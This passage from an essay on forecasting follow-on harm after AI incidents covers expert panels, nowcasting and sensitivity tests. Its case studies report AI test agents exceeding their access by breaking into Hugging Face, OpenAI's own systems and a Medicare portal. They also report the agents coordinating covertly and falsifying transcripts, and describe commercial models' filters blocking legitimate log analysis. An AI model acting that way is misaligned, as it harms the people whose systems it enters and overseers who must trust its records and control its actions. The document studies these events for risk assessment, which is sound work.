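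In a more extreme example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. An AI tool they used to read the AI Incident Database counted 2 such harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots instead of single cases.

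One estimate of the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm that went wrong, based mainly on figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total number of conversations in which people sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33% even as the total harm grew.

These figures are rough because they assume that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT users. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. But a forecaster who took a starting rate from the database would have got both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

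The coding agent's company can still use incident databases to write its list of scenarios, because one well-documented case is enough to show that harm can happen that way. A database also gives a minimum for the total harm so far. Neither use requires knowing how many incidents went unreported.

### Questioning a panel of experts

Some rows of the configuration have no data, so the company will have to ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An expert might say that the chance of an open route is between 5% and 40%, most likely 15%, and be 80% confident in that range. Asking for the limits and the confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

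The experts then discuss their answers, experienced forecasters question their reasons, and the experts revise their answers. The organisers use only the revised answers. They fit a probability distribution to each one and run a simulation many times. In each run, they pick one expert at random and use that expert's answers for every step.

Keeping each expert's answers together can give a different result from averaging each step separately. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance that there was an open route and an 80% chance that credentials remain outside if there was an open route, while another gives 10% and 20%. The first expert's answers imply a 32% chance of leaked credentials and the second's imply 2%, so the average is 17%. Averaging each step first would give 25% × 50%, or 12.5%, which is too low because the same expert gives the higher probability for both steps. The simulation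 also shows that the experts disagree by a factor of 16, which the team should know before relying on the 17% average.

Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field he knew well. A company could run the same test on whoever approves its configuration.

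With this procedure, a full risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, mostly because it has tens of parameters and the experts estimate each one for several levels of AI capability. The company's page has about ten numbers, each estimated for only one level, so a few days might be enough, but a few minutes at 06:00 would not be.

### From benchmark results to probabilities

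The same researchers have tried to connect such judgements to test results, so that they don't need a new expert panel for every new model. They start with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty. For about five of the tasks, they ask the experts how likely a step in an attack would be to succeed if that task were the hardest one the attacker's AI could solve more than nine times in ten.

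The experts' answers give a curve that converts test results into probabilities. If the experts say 10% for one task and 30% for a harder one, a system whose limit lies halfway between the two tasks gets 20%. The curve also gives a probability for any later system that takes the same test, at least until systems solve nearly every task and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

The method then combines the steps. When an attack needs every step, it multiplies the probabilities, as an event tree does. When any one of several steps is enough, it works out the chance that all of them fail. For instance, if an attacker can get in by deceiving an employee (30%) or through a software flaw (20%), the chance of getting in is

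1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

If the attacker must then install malicious software, with a 50% chance of success, the chance of doing both is 22%. Multiplying that chance by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the damage per success gives an expected annual loss.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this to nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The coding agent's company also couldn't use the numbers to forecast a day of follow-on harm, because they cover a year of deliberate attacks.

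For one of the nine models, the researchers compared nine human experts with a simulated panel, which they made by giving a language model different professional profiles. The two panels gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Their estimate of total risk was also lower, and they were less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI. The human experts disagreed among themselves far more about quantities than about probabilities, which suggests that a company should give its event rates wider ranges than its branch probabilities.

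*Scalable Delphi* (2026) found the opposite. A panel simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher risk estimates than one human panel, with an average gap of 12.8 percentage points, although it ranked the tasks in the same order. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since one result concerns total risk and the other the chance that an attack succeeds. But a company can't correct a language model's estimates by assuming they are always too low or always too high.

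A simulated panel would answer within minutes at 06:00. The main reason for caution is that its narrow ranges would make the forecast look more certain than it is. Agreement with human experts wouldn't show that the panel is right because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, two methods can agree and both be wrong. They don't yet have outcomes to check either method against.

### Whether to ask for the final answer directly

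One critic of the method thinks experts would give better estimates if someone described the AI system and asked them directly how much harm to expect. They could then use everything they know about the system, not just a benchmark score, and allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. For example, if an attack turns out to be very profitable, many more people will try it, and defenders will spend more on stopping it. The critic also doubts that easy agreement on narrow questions is a good sign. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the risk model, and this disagreement stays hidden because the organisers choose the model.

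The developers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and they cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. They also worry that experts who answer one broad question may each be imagining a different attack. An explicit model shows where the risk comes from, which a single number can't. They concede that they don't know whether the better answers on each step make up for the errors from combining them. They also concede that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation. They would like to try both approaches and use the direct answers to calibrate the model, but haven't had the time or money.

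A model is more useful to a duty team than it is for an annual estimate, because new evidence will keep arriving. If an engineer confirms an open route at 07:00, the team can use an event tree to work out how far to move the forecast, while a panel that gave only one overall number would have to meet again. Some of the effects a model leaves out also matter less within 24 hours, since few attackers or defenders will change their plans that quickly. The critic is still right that a model can miss considerations. With little extra work, the company can guard against this by also asking its panel for the final probability in a few of the scenarios and looking into any large gap between the panel's answers and the model's.

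### Leaving room for a failure nobody listed

According to Jackson and colleagues, traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most failures in advance, which fits a reactor much better than an AI system that works on open-ended tasks. The configuration therefore needs some probability for routes to harm that it doesn't list. Bayesian networks usually handle this with a leak term, the probability that the harm happens even if none of the listed causes produces it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

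If the routes are independent, adding it is easy:

P(further harm) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − P(harm by a listed route))

The leak, the allowance for unlisted routes, matters most when the team is deciding whether the incident is over. In the invented case at 06:00, with 95% rollback coverage and no sign of the shared library, the running copies give 30%, the leaked credentials 2% and the rollback itself 2%, for a combined 33%. Adding a 5% leak raises this to 36%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. Once the company has repaired every copy, only the 2% from the credentials remains, and the same leak raises the forecast to 7%.

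The 5% could come from past incidents. Suppose somebody checks the list against 20 earlier ones and finds none in which an unlisted route led to further harm within a day. If every value of the probability was considered equally likely before the check, the average after it is 1/22, or about 5%. This only works if whoever wrote the list hadn't already studied those incidents, because otherwise the list would cover them by design. The direct question to the panel gives a second estimate. If the experts say 45% and the listed routes give only 33%, the leak would have to be 18% to explain the gap, and the company should ask the experts what they have in mind.

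Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) present a more rigorous method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test session will reveal a type of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The reasoning is similar to that of a naturalist who keeps finding new species and infers that there are probably many more to find. The developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, without invalidating the 95% confidence level.

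They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 types of failure. The chance that a session would reveal a new type started at about 15%, which is the share of sessions with any failure, because at first every failure is new. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance had fallen below 10%.

The 10% limit is too high for the 5% row, and it measures something different. If the invented company ran 10,000 sessions a day, the limit would allow 1,000 of them to have failures of a type that testing had missed. Most of these failures would presumably be harmless, but the method doesn't account for severity.

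The company could count only failures that destroy data by an unlisted route. Li and colleagues leave the definition open, but suggest treating a failure as new if existing safeguards wouldn't prevent it. Even if 30,000 sessions produced no such failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be at least one per 10,000 sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would give a 63% chance of a failure in the next 24 hours. The true chance may be far smaller, but 30,000 sessions are too few to show that.

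The guarantee also covers only the system the developer tested, on a known mix of tasks, and a faulty update produces a different system. So the method doesn't provide a usable starting value for the hours after an incident. It could help earlier, when the company is deciding whether its list of scenarios is long enough. If test sessions keep producing failures that fit none of the scenarios, the list needs more work before anyone relies on it.

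## Updating the forecast as reports arrive

Once the configuration exists, the duty team's forecasting work from 06:00 is mostly routine. At each update, the team logs new reports, removes duplicates, corrects the exposure, recalculates the forecast and records why it changed. The calculation is the same gamma update as for the running fault. It is harder to judge which reports describe new events, how many losses are still unreported, and how much weight to give a few hours without new reports.

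### The first hour, the first day and the first three days

In the first hour, the team should publish a forecast based on the starting values and the three reports, even though the forecast will soon need revising. The team should also call the three customers to ask when the data disappeared and how they noticed. By 07:00 it should have a log, a count of running copies by version, and one forecast for each response under consideration.

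For the rest of the first day, the team should update on a fixed schedule, perhaps hourly until noon and every three hours after that. Nobody has tested such a schedule for AI incidents, but this one follows aftershock forecasters' practice of updating less often as time passes. A team that updates only when something happens will mostly update on bad news and ignore the quiet hours, so its forecast will drift upwards. The team should still update immediately on evidence that changes a row of the configuration, such as the discovery of an open route to the internet.

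On the second and third days, many reports will describe old losses, and the team can use them to correct its estimate of how long customers take to report. It should also check its count of running copies against a separate source, such as billing records. By then most of the remaining risk may come from leaked credentials or scheduled scripts, so updates will depend more on searches for these than on customers' reports.

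### Two times for every report

Each entry in the log needs both the time of the loss and the time the report arrived, because the two can be months apart. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of concerning model behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A count by arrival time would show six events in one day, but OpenAI had observed the behaviour over the previous six months.

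The log should also use a single time zone. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, when it was 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Canberra. The press has reported both dates, so a clerk who matches reports by date could easily record one break-in as two.

Duplicate reports are common in public records. In the copy of the AI Incident Database that Abraham and colleagues used, 5,300 reports described 1,200 incidents, an average of more than four reports each. The duty team will have fewer duplicates, but even one can change the forecast. If a customer and its IT supplier both report the same loss and the team counts four losses instead of three, the forecast at 95% rollback coverage rises from 30% to 37%. The team could also make the opposite mistake and merge two customers' losses because the same supplier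 reported both. Matching reports by the customer's account number is safer than matching them by the reporter's name.

The exposure estimate also needs correcting. Suppose the team discovers at noon that the rollback missed 1,000 copies, not the 500 it had assumed. Even if no new losses have been reported, the forecast for the next 24 hours rises from 30% to 48%.

### Estimating losses that nobody has reported yet

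Some customers will not have noticed their losses by 06:00. Epidemiologists have the same problem when test results arrive days after people fall ill. They deal with it by nowcasting, which means estimating how many events have happened but not yet been reported. Nowcasting requires a delay distribution, which is the share of events reported within one hour, two hours and so on.

If people would by now have reported only 20% of the losses from a given hour, the absence of reports from that hour provides a fifth as much evidence as it would with complete reporting. Multiplying each block's deployment-hours by the share of losses that people would have reported by now gives the hours that the team has effectively observed. In the table below, the shares are invented, and two of the three reported losses happened before 02:00.

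| Time of loss | Deployment-hours | Share reported by 06:00 | Hours effectively observed | Losses reported | Expected losses not yet reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–02:00 | 20,000 | 70% | 14,000 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 02:00–04:00 | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 04:00–06:00 | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 28,000 | 3 | 1.4 |

The gamma update still adds three losses to the starting value, but it now adds 28,000 hours instead of 60,000. The average rate becomes 3.5 per 78,000 deployment-hours, and multiplying it by the 32,000 unobserved hours gives the 1.4 in the last column. There is a 70% chance that at least one customer has already lost data without reporting it. The forecast at 95% rollback coverage rises from 30% to 39%, because the same three reports now come from fewer observed hours.

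A simpler method divides each count by its share. That gives a similar total of 4.9 losses, but it estimates zero for the last two hours, because zero divided by 20% is zero. The team knows least about those hours. Pooling the blocks avoids this mistake as long as the rate was about the same all night.

The share of losses reported within a given time has to be estimated from earlier incidents. If the current incident began at midnight, every delay in the log at 06:00 is shorter than six hours, because a customer who lost data at midnight and will report it at 09:00 isn't in the log yet. A team that estimated delays from its own first reports would underestimate how long people take to report and how many losses are still unreported.

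Abraham and colleagues include a nowcasting step of this kind in their method for incident databases, where reporting delays are much longer. The mean delay for self-driving cars was 170 days. Correcting for delays that long may help someone studying yearly trends, but it is of little use to a duty team.

### What six quiet hours are worth

Suppose no reports arrive between 06:00 and 12:00. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume again that by 06:00 the team had heard of every earlier loss, and that customers report new losses immediately.

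If the team knows that rollback coverage is 95%, the silence barely changes its forecast for the next 24 hours, which falls from 30.4% to 29.8%. The 500 remaining copies run for 3,000 deployment-hours during the silence, and the expected number of losses under the model is about 0.1, so silence was likely whether the fault was slow or fast.

The silence changes the forecast more if the team doubts that the rollback worked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it failed entirely and all 10,000 copies are still faulty. The 06:00 forecast is then the weighted average of 98% and 30%, or 44%. Out of 1,000 such incidents, the rollback would fail in 200, and under the model only 44 of those would stay quiet for six hours. It would work in the other 800, and 728 of those would stay quiet. After a quiet morning, the chance that the rollback failed is therefore 44 out of 772, or about 6%, and the forecast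 falls to 33%.

Slow reporting weakens this evidence. If customers report only half of any new losses by noon, 86 of the 200 failed rollbacks would look quiet, as would 763 of the 800 successful ones.

| What the team believes at 06:00 | Forecast at 06:00 | Forecast at 12:00 after no reports | Chance at 12:00 that the rollback failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage is 95% | 30.4% | 29.8% | None, by assumption |
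| 20% chance of total failure; customers report at once | 44% | 33% | 6% |
| 20% chance of total failure; half of new losses reported by noon | 44% | 37% | 10% |

Abraham and colleagues treat a lack of recorded incidents for a harm as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". That is sensible for a database with delays of several months. A duty team can be more exact by treating a lack of reports like an empty log search and using the share of losses reported so far as the detection rate.

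An engineer can learn more quickly whether the rollback failed entirely by checking the version number on 20 copies chosen at random. After a total failure, all 20 would have the faulty version, compared with about one if the rollback had reached 95% of copies. But this check can't show that the restored version is safe. The quiet hours provide some evidence of that, since losses would continue if the restored version had the same fault.

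A single report would change the forecast more than six hours without reports, and the size of the change depends on when the harm occurred. Suppose the chance that the rollback had failed was 20% at 06:00, and one customer reports data loss at 11:00. If the customer lost the data at 10:00, the chance of a failed rollback rises to 44% and the noon forecast to 64%. If the customer lost it at 04:00 and has only just noticed, the fault was somewhat more dangerous than the team thought, but the rollback seems no more likely to have failed. The noon forecast is then 39%, which is slightly too low because a seven-hour delay suggests that other customers may also be slow to report.

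### Why the forecast moved

A forecast can fall simply because less of its window remains. The original question covered 06:00 today to 06:00 tomorrow, so by noon only 18 hours are left. With coverage known to be 95%, the probability of a loss in those hours is 23.5%, down from 30.4% for the full window. The shorter window alone lowers it to 24.1%, and the evidence from six quiet hours lowers it by only another 0.6 points. A manager who saw just the 30.4% and 23.5% might think the evidence had improved a good deal.

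The team can publish two forecasts in each update, one for the original window and one for the next 24 hours, and note the cause of each change beside it. The cause might be a new loss, a late report, a corrected copy count, a search result, a changed assumption or the passage of time. If a change has several causes, the team can apply them one at a time, rerunning the calculation after each, to see how much each contributed. The order affects the split slightly, so it should stay the same in every update.

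Changed assumptions need the most care. If an analyst raises the chance of a failed rollback from 20% to 40% at 09:00 because a colleague seems worried, the forecast rises by about 14 points with no new observation. The colleague may be right, but a reader of the log should be able to see that the rise came from a changed assumption.

### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

A forecaster following the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have faced nearly all of these problems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity, with some safeguards switched off, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of the production systems between 11 and 13 July.

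During those three days, nobody had all the information that a forecast needed. Hugging Face could see an intruder moving through its systems but didn't know how many agents were involved or who ran them. OpenAI could have counted the agents but didn't know that they were attacking anyone, and its staff were launching more groups of them as the intrusion developed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, later found that agents joined in large numbers as new groups started on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. They attribute the drop in activity to these runs ending and to the lack of useful results.

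Much of that drop depended on a test schedule at another company, but to Hugging Face it could have looked like successful containment or the natural decline of a self-exciting process. A forecast that projected the decline forward would have been right only until someone started a new batch of agents.

The attack became public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the original weakness, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. A forecaster could therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance of a second break-in by the same path. But Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack, and it was still assessing whether customer or partner data had been affected. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the source was still active.

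By then, Hugging Face had also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because submitting real attack commands looked like an attack. It switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines, and it recommends choosing such a model before an incident. A duty team that plans to sort its logs with AI should also choose one in advance.

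Those 17,000 events were part of one attack, not 17,000 separate harms. Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, published on 27 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026), groups about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July into about 6,280 clusters (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The same attack can therefore be counted as one incident, 6,280 clusters or 17,600 actions. A rate calculated from the actions would measure how busy the agents were and would be of little use for estimating the chance of another victim.

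The source was still active. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator access to parts of the company's own research systems. In one of these runs, agents based on a different model used material left over from the earlier activity. This is the third route to further harm, and it had stayed open after OpenAI thought it had dealt with an earlier compromise on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but its staff had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. They had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about OpenAI's own data.

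The attribution came on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The same outside account had also appeared in both investigations. The two companies were investigating the same incident. A forecaster who had treated the investigations as unrelated on 19 July would have counted one source of danger as two and misjudged the danger in each case.

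From 20 July a forecaster inside OpenAI could estimate exposure, because the company knew which models were involved and could stop them, but an accurate count was still difficult. By 23 July staff reported that all workloads using that family of internal models had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little traffic. A forecast that assumed the shutdown was complete on 23 July would have missed at least that version.

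The list of victims grew too. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) named only Hugging Face. An update on 28 July added four accounts on four other services, and a few accounts that agents had accessed in other tests. The four accounts were affected by the attack that ended on 13 July, so their addition was a late report of old events.

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. The outside investigators published theirs the same day. Two of them were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in that set of tests. An outsider could now calculate a rough rate per agent for the first time, but the figures came six weeks too late for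 a 24-hour forecast.

Forecasters could use the outside investigation's report to estimate how agents behaved in one week of one test, but not how many other incidents had gone unnoticed. The three researchers spent six days on site and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale, so some of the evidence was unreliable.

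The technical report also shows what a forecaster at OpenAI could have known before the attack. On 27 June, responders following up an alert found agents using a shared software store to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline and tightened access, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response didn't recognize the significance of the messages between agents at the time, although responders had noticed the message board a week earlier.

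OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is less clear how high a forecast on 7 July should have been. That depends on how many similar alerts had not been followed by a serious attack, and people looking back after an attack tend to remember only the alerts that preceded it. Still, a single log of the June and July findings would have shown a repeated fault and a fix that nobody had tested for long.

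### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to look for older incidents. It found the Medicare break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had been researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to the portal, which holds aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

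Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released.

| Event | Date in Canberra | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
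| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

The first section's figure of 84 days between the breach and the notification runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Mixing time zones makes a trivial difference here, but the same mistake in a 24-hour forecast could place a loss outside the forecast period.

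Each stage of the delay had a different cause. For up to 54 days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the incident, which came to light only in a review of billions of agent runs. The company then took another 29 days to tell the people affected. Its email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which was checked once a day, and was not seen for almost a day and a half. Staff spent the next four days confirming the weakness before they switched the portal off. Anyone else who found the weakness during those 88 days might have been able to use it.

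A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the five days start when the developer becomes aware of the breach. If a similar rule had applied in Australia and covered this case, the notification would have come by about day 59 instead of day 83, but the first 54 days of the delay would have remained.

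OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). For a forecaster who receives such reports, this is clearly right. A two-line warning on 12 August that an agent had entered the portal would have let Services Australia close it and search its own logs four weeks sooner, even if OpenAI could not yet say what the agent had read.

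Kwon also said that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more old incidents will probably come to light. People outside the company have already revealed some. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted messages for one another on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers made the episode public in September. A plot of such disclosures by the date they were reported will show a surge in the autumn of 2026, and much of it will reflect how hard people were looking.

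These cases also show that a nowcast can be badly wrong when it relies on the delays known so far. In mid-July, a forecaster who knew only of the Hugging Face attack would have seen a delay of a few days between the harm and its disclosure, which would have suggested that almost every incident from June was already public. But the Medicare break-in was by then four weeks old, and nobody in Australia would hear of it for another eight weeks.

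## Testing how far the answer depends on unknowns

Reporting delays are only one of the inputs that could make the coding agent's 30% forecast badly wrong. Before anyone acts on the forecast, the duty team should test its sensitivity, meaning how much it changes when an input or assumption changes.

The doubt can come from three places. The team may have measured an input badly, such as the number of copies that the rollback missed. The forecast may need a system parameter that nobody has measured, such as the reporting fraction (the share of losses so far that responders have heard of). Or the forecasting model may be wrong, for instance because losses spread from customer to customer. A recount can fix a bad measurement, but measuring a new parameter takes a new test, and to settle doubt about the model, an engineer usually has to find out how the fault works.

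### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The base case has 95% rollback coverage, assumes customers have reported every loss, and gives the starting value as much weight as 50,000 deployment-hours of earlier experience.

| Change from the base case | Reason for doubt | Chance of a further loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| Rollback coverage is 99% | The team may have miscounted copies | 7% |
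| Rollback coverage is 80% | The team may have miscounted copies | 72% |
| Customers have reported half of the losses | Nobody has measured this | 39% |
| Customers have reported a tenth of the losses | Nobody has measured this | 49% |
| The 50,000 hours of prior exposure are removed | Earlier faults may be a poor guide to this one | 47% |

Coverage matters most because the risk comes from the copies that the rollback missed. Raising coverage from 95% to 99% cuts the number of faulty copies from 500 to 100. Near 95%, each percentage point of coverage changes the forecast by about five points.

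The reporting fraction seems to matter much less, but this is misleading for a reason that changing one input at a time can't show. If customers have reported only a tenth of the losses, the true rate could be ten times the reported one, yet the forecast rises only to 49%.

### Changing several inputs together

The next table keeps coverage at 95% and changes the reporting fraction and the starting value together.

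| | All losses reported | A tenth of losses reported |
|---|---|---|
| With the 50,000 hours of prior exposure | 30% | 49% |
| Without them | 47% | 98% |

The two changes add 19 and 17 points separately but 68 points together. The starting value had kept the forecast low because its 50,000 hours of mostly harmless experience outweigh three reports from the equivalent of only 6,000 fully observed hours. Without that experience, the low reporting fraction raises the forecast much more.

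With more inputs, forecasters usually run a simulation that draws them all at random many times, as Murray and colleagues do with their experts' estimates. The duty team has few enough inputs to calculate every combination. Three values of coverage (99%, 95% and 80%), three of the reporting fraction (1, 0.5 and 0.1) and two starting values make 18 combinations, with forecasts from 7% to more than 99%. Only five of these forecasts are below the base forecast, and all five assume 99% coverage. The base case was therefore optimistic, mainly because it assumed complete reporting.

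These 18 results are a stress test, and would become a probability distribution only if someone assigned a probability to each combination. Inputs that tend to be wrong together also need to vary together. For example, a company that has lost track of its customers' own machines may have both lower coverage and slower reports than it thinks.

### Dividing the spread among the inputs

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the spread in a forecast comes from each input. For any one input,

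index = variance of the average forecast at each value of the input / variance of all the forecasts

As an example, if the four forecasts in the small table above are equally likely, their average is 56% and their variance (the average squared distance from 56%) is about 633. For the starting value, the two forecasts that use the 50,000 hours average 40% and the other two average 73%. Each of these averages is about 16 points from 56%, so their variance is about 267. For the reporting fraction, the averages are 39% and 74%, with a variance of about 303. Dividing each variance by 633 gives an index of 42% for the starting value and 48% for the reporting fraction. The remaining 10% comes from how the two interact.

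An input's index shows what share of the variance would disappear, on average, if the team learned that input's true value, so the indices help the team decide what to measure next. If coverage is also unknown and could be 99% or 80%, it accounts for 72% of the variance, the reporting fraction for 10% and the starting value for 9%. The team should then check coverage first. After that, the other two inputs account for all the remaining variance, and the team has to recalculate the indices.

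The ranking depends on the ranges people supply. If the team had been sure that coverage was between 94% and 96%, coverage would have ranked last. A careless guess with a very wide range can make a minor input look like the most important one.

### Comparing models that fit the same reports

Every combination in these tests relies on the assumption that each faulty copy is equally dangerous, so the tests don't check the model itself. To test that assumption, the team has to replace it. All the versions below are consistent with the three reported losses.

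| What the team assumes about the fault | Chance of a further loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| It strikes all 500 remaining copies at a constant rate | 30% |
| The same, but customers use the agent twice as heavily during the day | 50% |
| It affects only 400 customers with an unusual database, and the rollback reached all of them | 0% |
| It affects only those 400, and the rollback missed half of them | 92% |
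| It spreads through a shared library, and no faulty copies remain | 66% |

The two rows with the unusual database show that an average coverage figure can be of little use. Coverage may be 95% overall, but the forecast depends on whether the missed 5% includes the customers at risk. If the rollback's misses were random, the forecast would be 30% again.

The team would do better to report both the 30% and the 66% than to publish an average weighted by the models' plausibility. USGS can use a weighted average for aftershock productivity because it can take the weights from past sequences, but the coding agent's company has no such record for its models. An average would also hide that finishing the rollback reduces the risk under one model, while withdrawing the library reduces it under the other. The team would also do well to find out which databases the three customers used and whether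 they had installed the library.

### What a count of reports cannot separate

Nobody can work out the reporting fraction from the reports alone. If the event rate is λ, the reporting fraction is r and the exposure is x, the probability of k reports varies with λ and r as

(λrx)^k × exp(−λrx)

The expected number of reports depends only on the product of the two unknowns, the loss rate and the fraction of losses reported. One loss per 20,000 deployment-hours with complete reporting gives the same expected count by 06:00, three reports, as one loss per 2,000 deployment-hours with a tenth reported. Over the remaining 12,000 deployment-hours, the chance of a further loss is 45% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

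Even with 300 reports from a hundred times the exposure, the team would know the product of the loss rate and the fraction of losses reported quite precisely, but could not separate the two. A good forecasting record would not settle the matter either. Both cases predict the same number of future reports, so a team that predicts reports accurately could be missing nine losses out of ten.

Software that treats the reporting fraction as unknown may appear to estimate it from the reports, even though the apparent evidence comes entirely from the starting value. Suppose the team considers values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 equally likely. With the 50,000 hours in the starting value, the three reports lower the probability that the fraction is 0.1 from 33% to about 1%, because such poor reporting would imply a far higher loss rate than earlier updates had. Without those hours, the same three reports raise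 it to 57%.

To tell the two apart, the team needs a way to find losses that doesn't rely on customers reporting them. It could pick 2,000 customers at random from those who have reported nothing, and compare their databases with the previous night's backups. If customers had reported every loss, the check would find none. If they had reported only a tenth, there would be about 27 unreported losses, with five in the sample on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

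If the company has another list of losses, such as one from its storage provider, it can check how many of the customers on that list had reported their loss. Two out of ten would suggest a reporting fraction of about 20%. This works only if the list doesn't favour losses that customers are more likely to notice. If the provider flags only the largest deletions, for example, the estimate would be too high, because customers are more likely to notice and report those.

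A rate is hard to estimate from a count of events when nobody has recorded the exposure, such as miles driven. Among the self-driving companies that Pan and colleagues studied, Waymo would rank worst by number of exits from autonomous mode, but it had the lowest rate. It had 224 exits, or 0.083 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox had 58, or 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate.

### What to measure first

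The ranking below is a judgement about the coding agent case, based on how much each parameter changes the forecast and how quickly someone could measure it. For an agent suspected of copying itself, searching for hidden copies would come first.

| Priority | System parameter | How the company could measure it | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rollback coverage, by version and location | Ask every copy for its version and compare the total with billing records | Nothing, unless the company publishes it, although customers can check their own copies |
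| 2 | Reporting fraction | Check a random sample of customers who have reported nothing | A rough figure from a regulator's survey |
| 3 | Destructive commands per task-hour, including blocked ones | Count them in the agents' logs | Almost nothing |
| 4 | Share of destructive commands that do harm | Issue test commands in an isolated copy of the service | Part of it, with access to the same version |
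| 5 | Detection rate of a log search | Run a drill with planted credentials | Nothing |
| 6 | Reproduction number and half-life | Plant a harmless fault and trace who picks it up | Clues from public download records |

The reproduction number is last because it is slow to measure, but it would move up the list if early evidence put it near 1, where forecasts become unstable. The team can measure the first two parameters on the morning of the incident. The others need work beforehand, and the company would have to repeat some of it whenever the agent changes. Pan and colleagues warn that a reported incident rate depends on the system configuration and the way it was measured, as well as on the AI model.

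Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage on coverage, the parameter that matters most. A regulator who knew every base-case value except coverage could only put the risk between 7% and 72%. A coverage figure from the company would remove most of that range. Pan and colleagues note that detailed field data are often proprietary, and they want incident registries to publish the number of deployed systems and the task-hours or tool calls behind each count. Coding agents have no public record like California's mileage reports.

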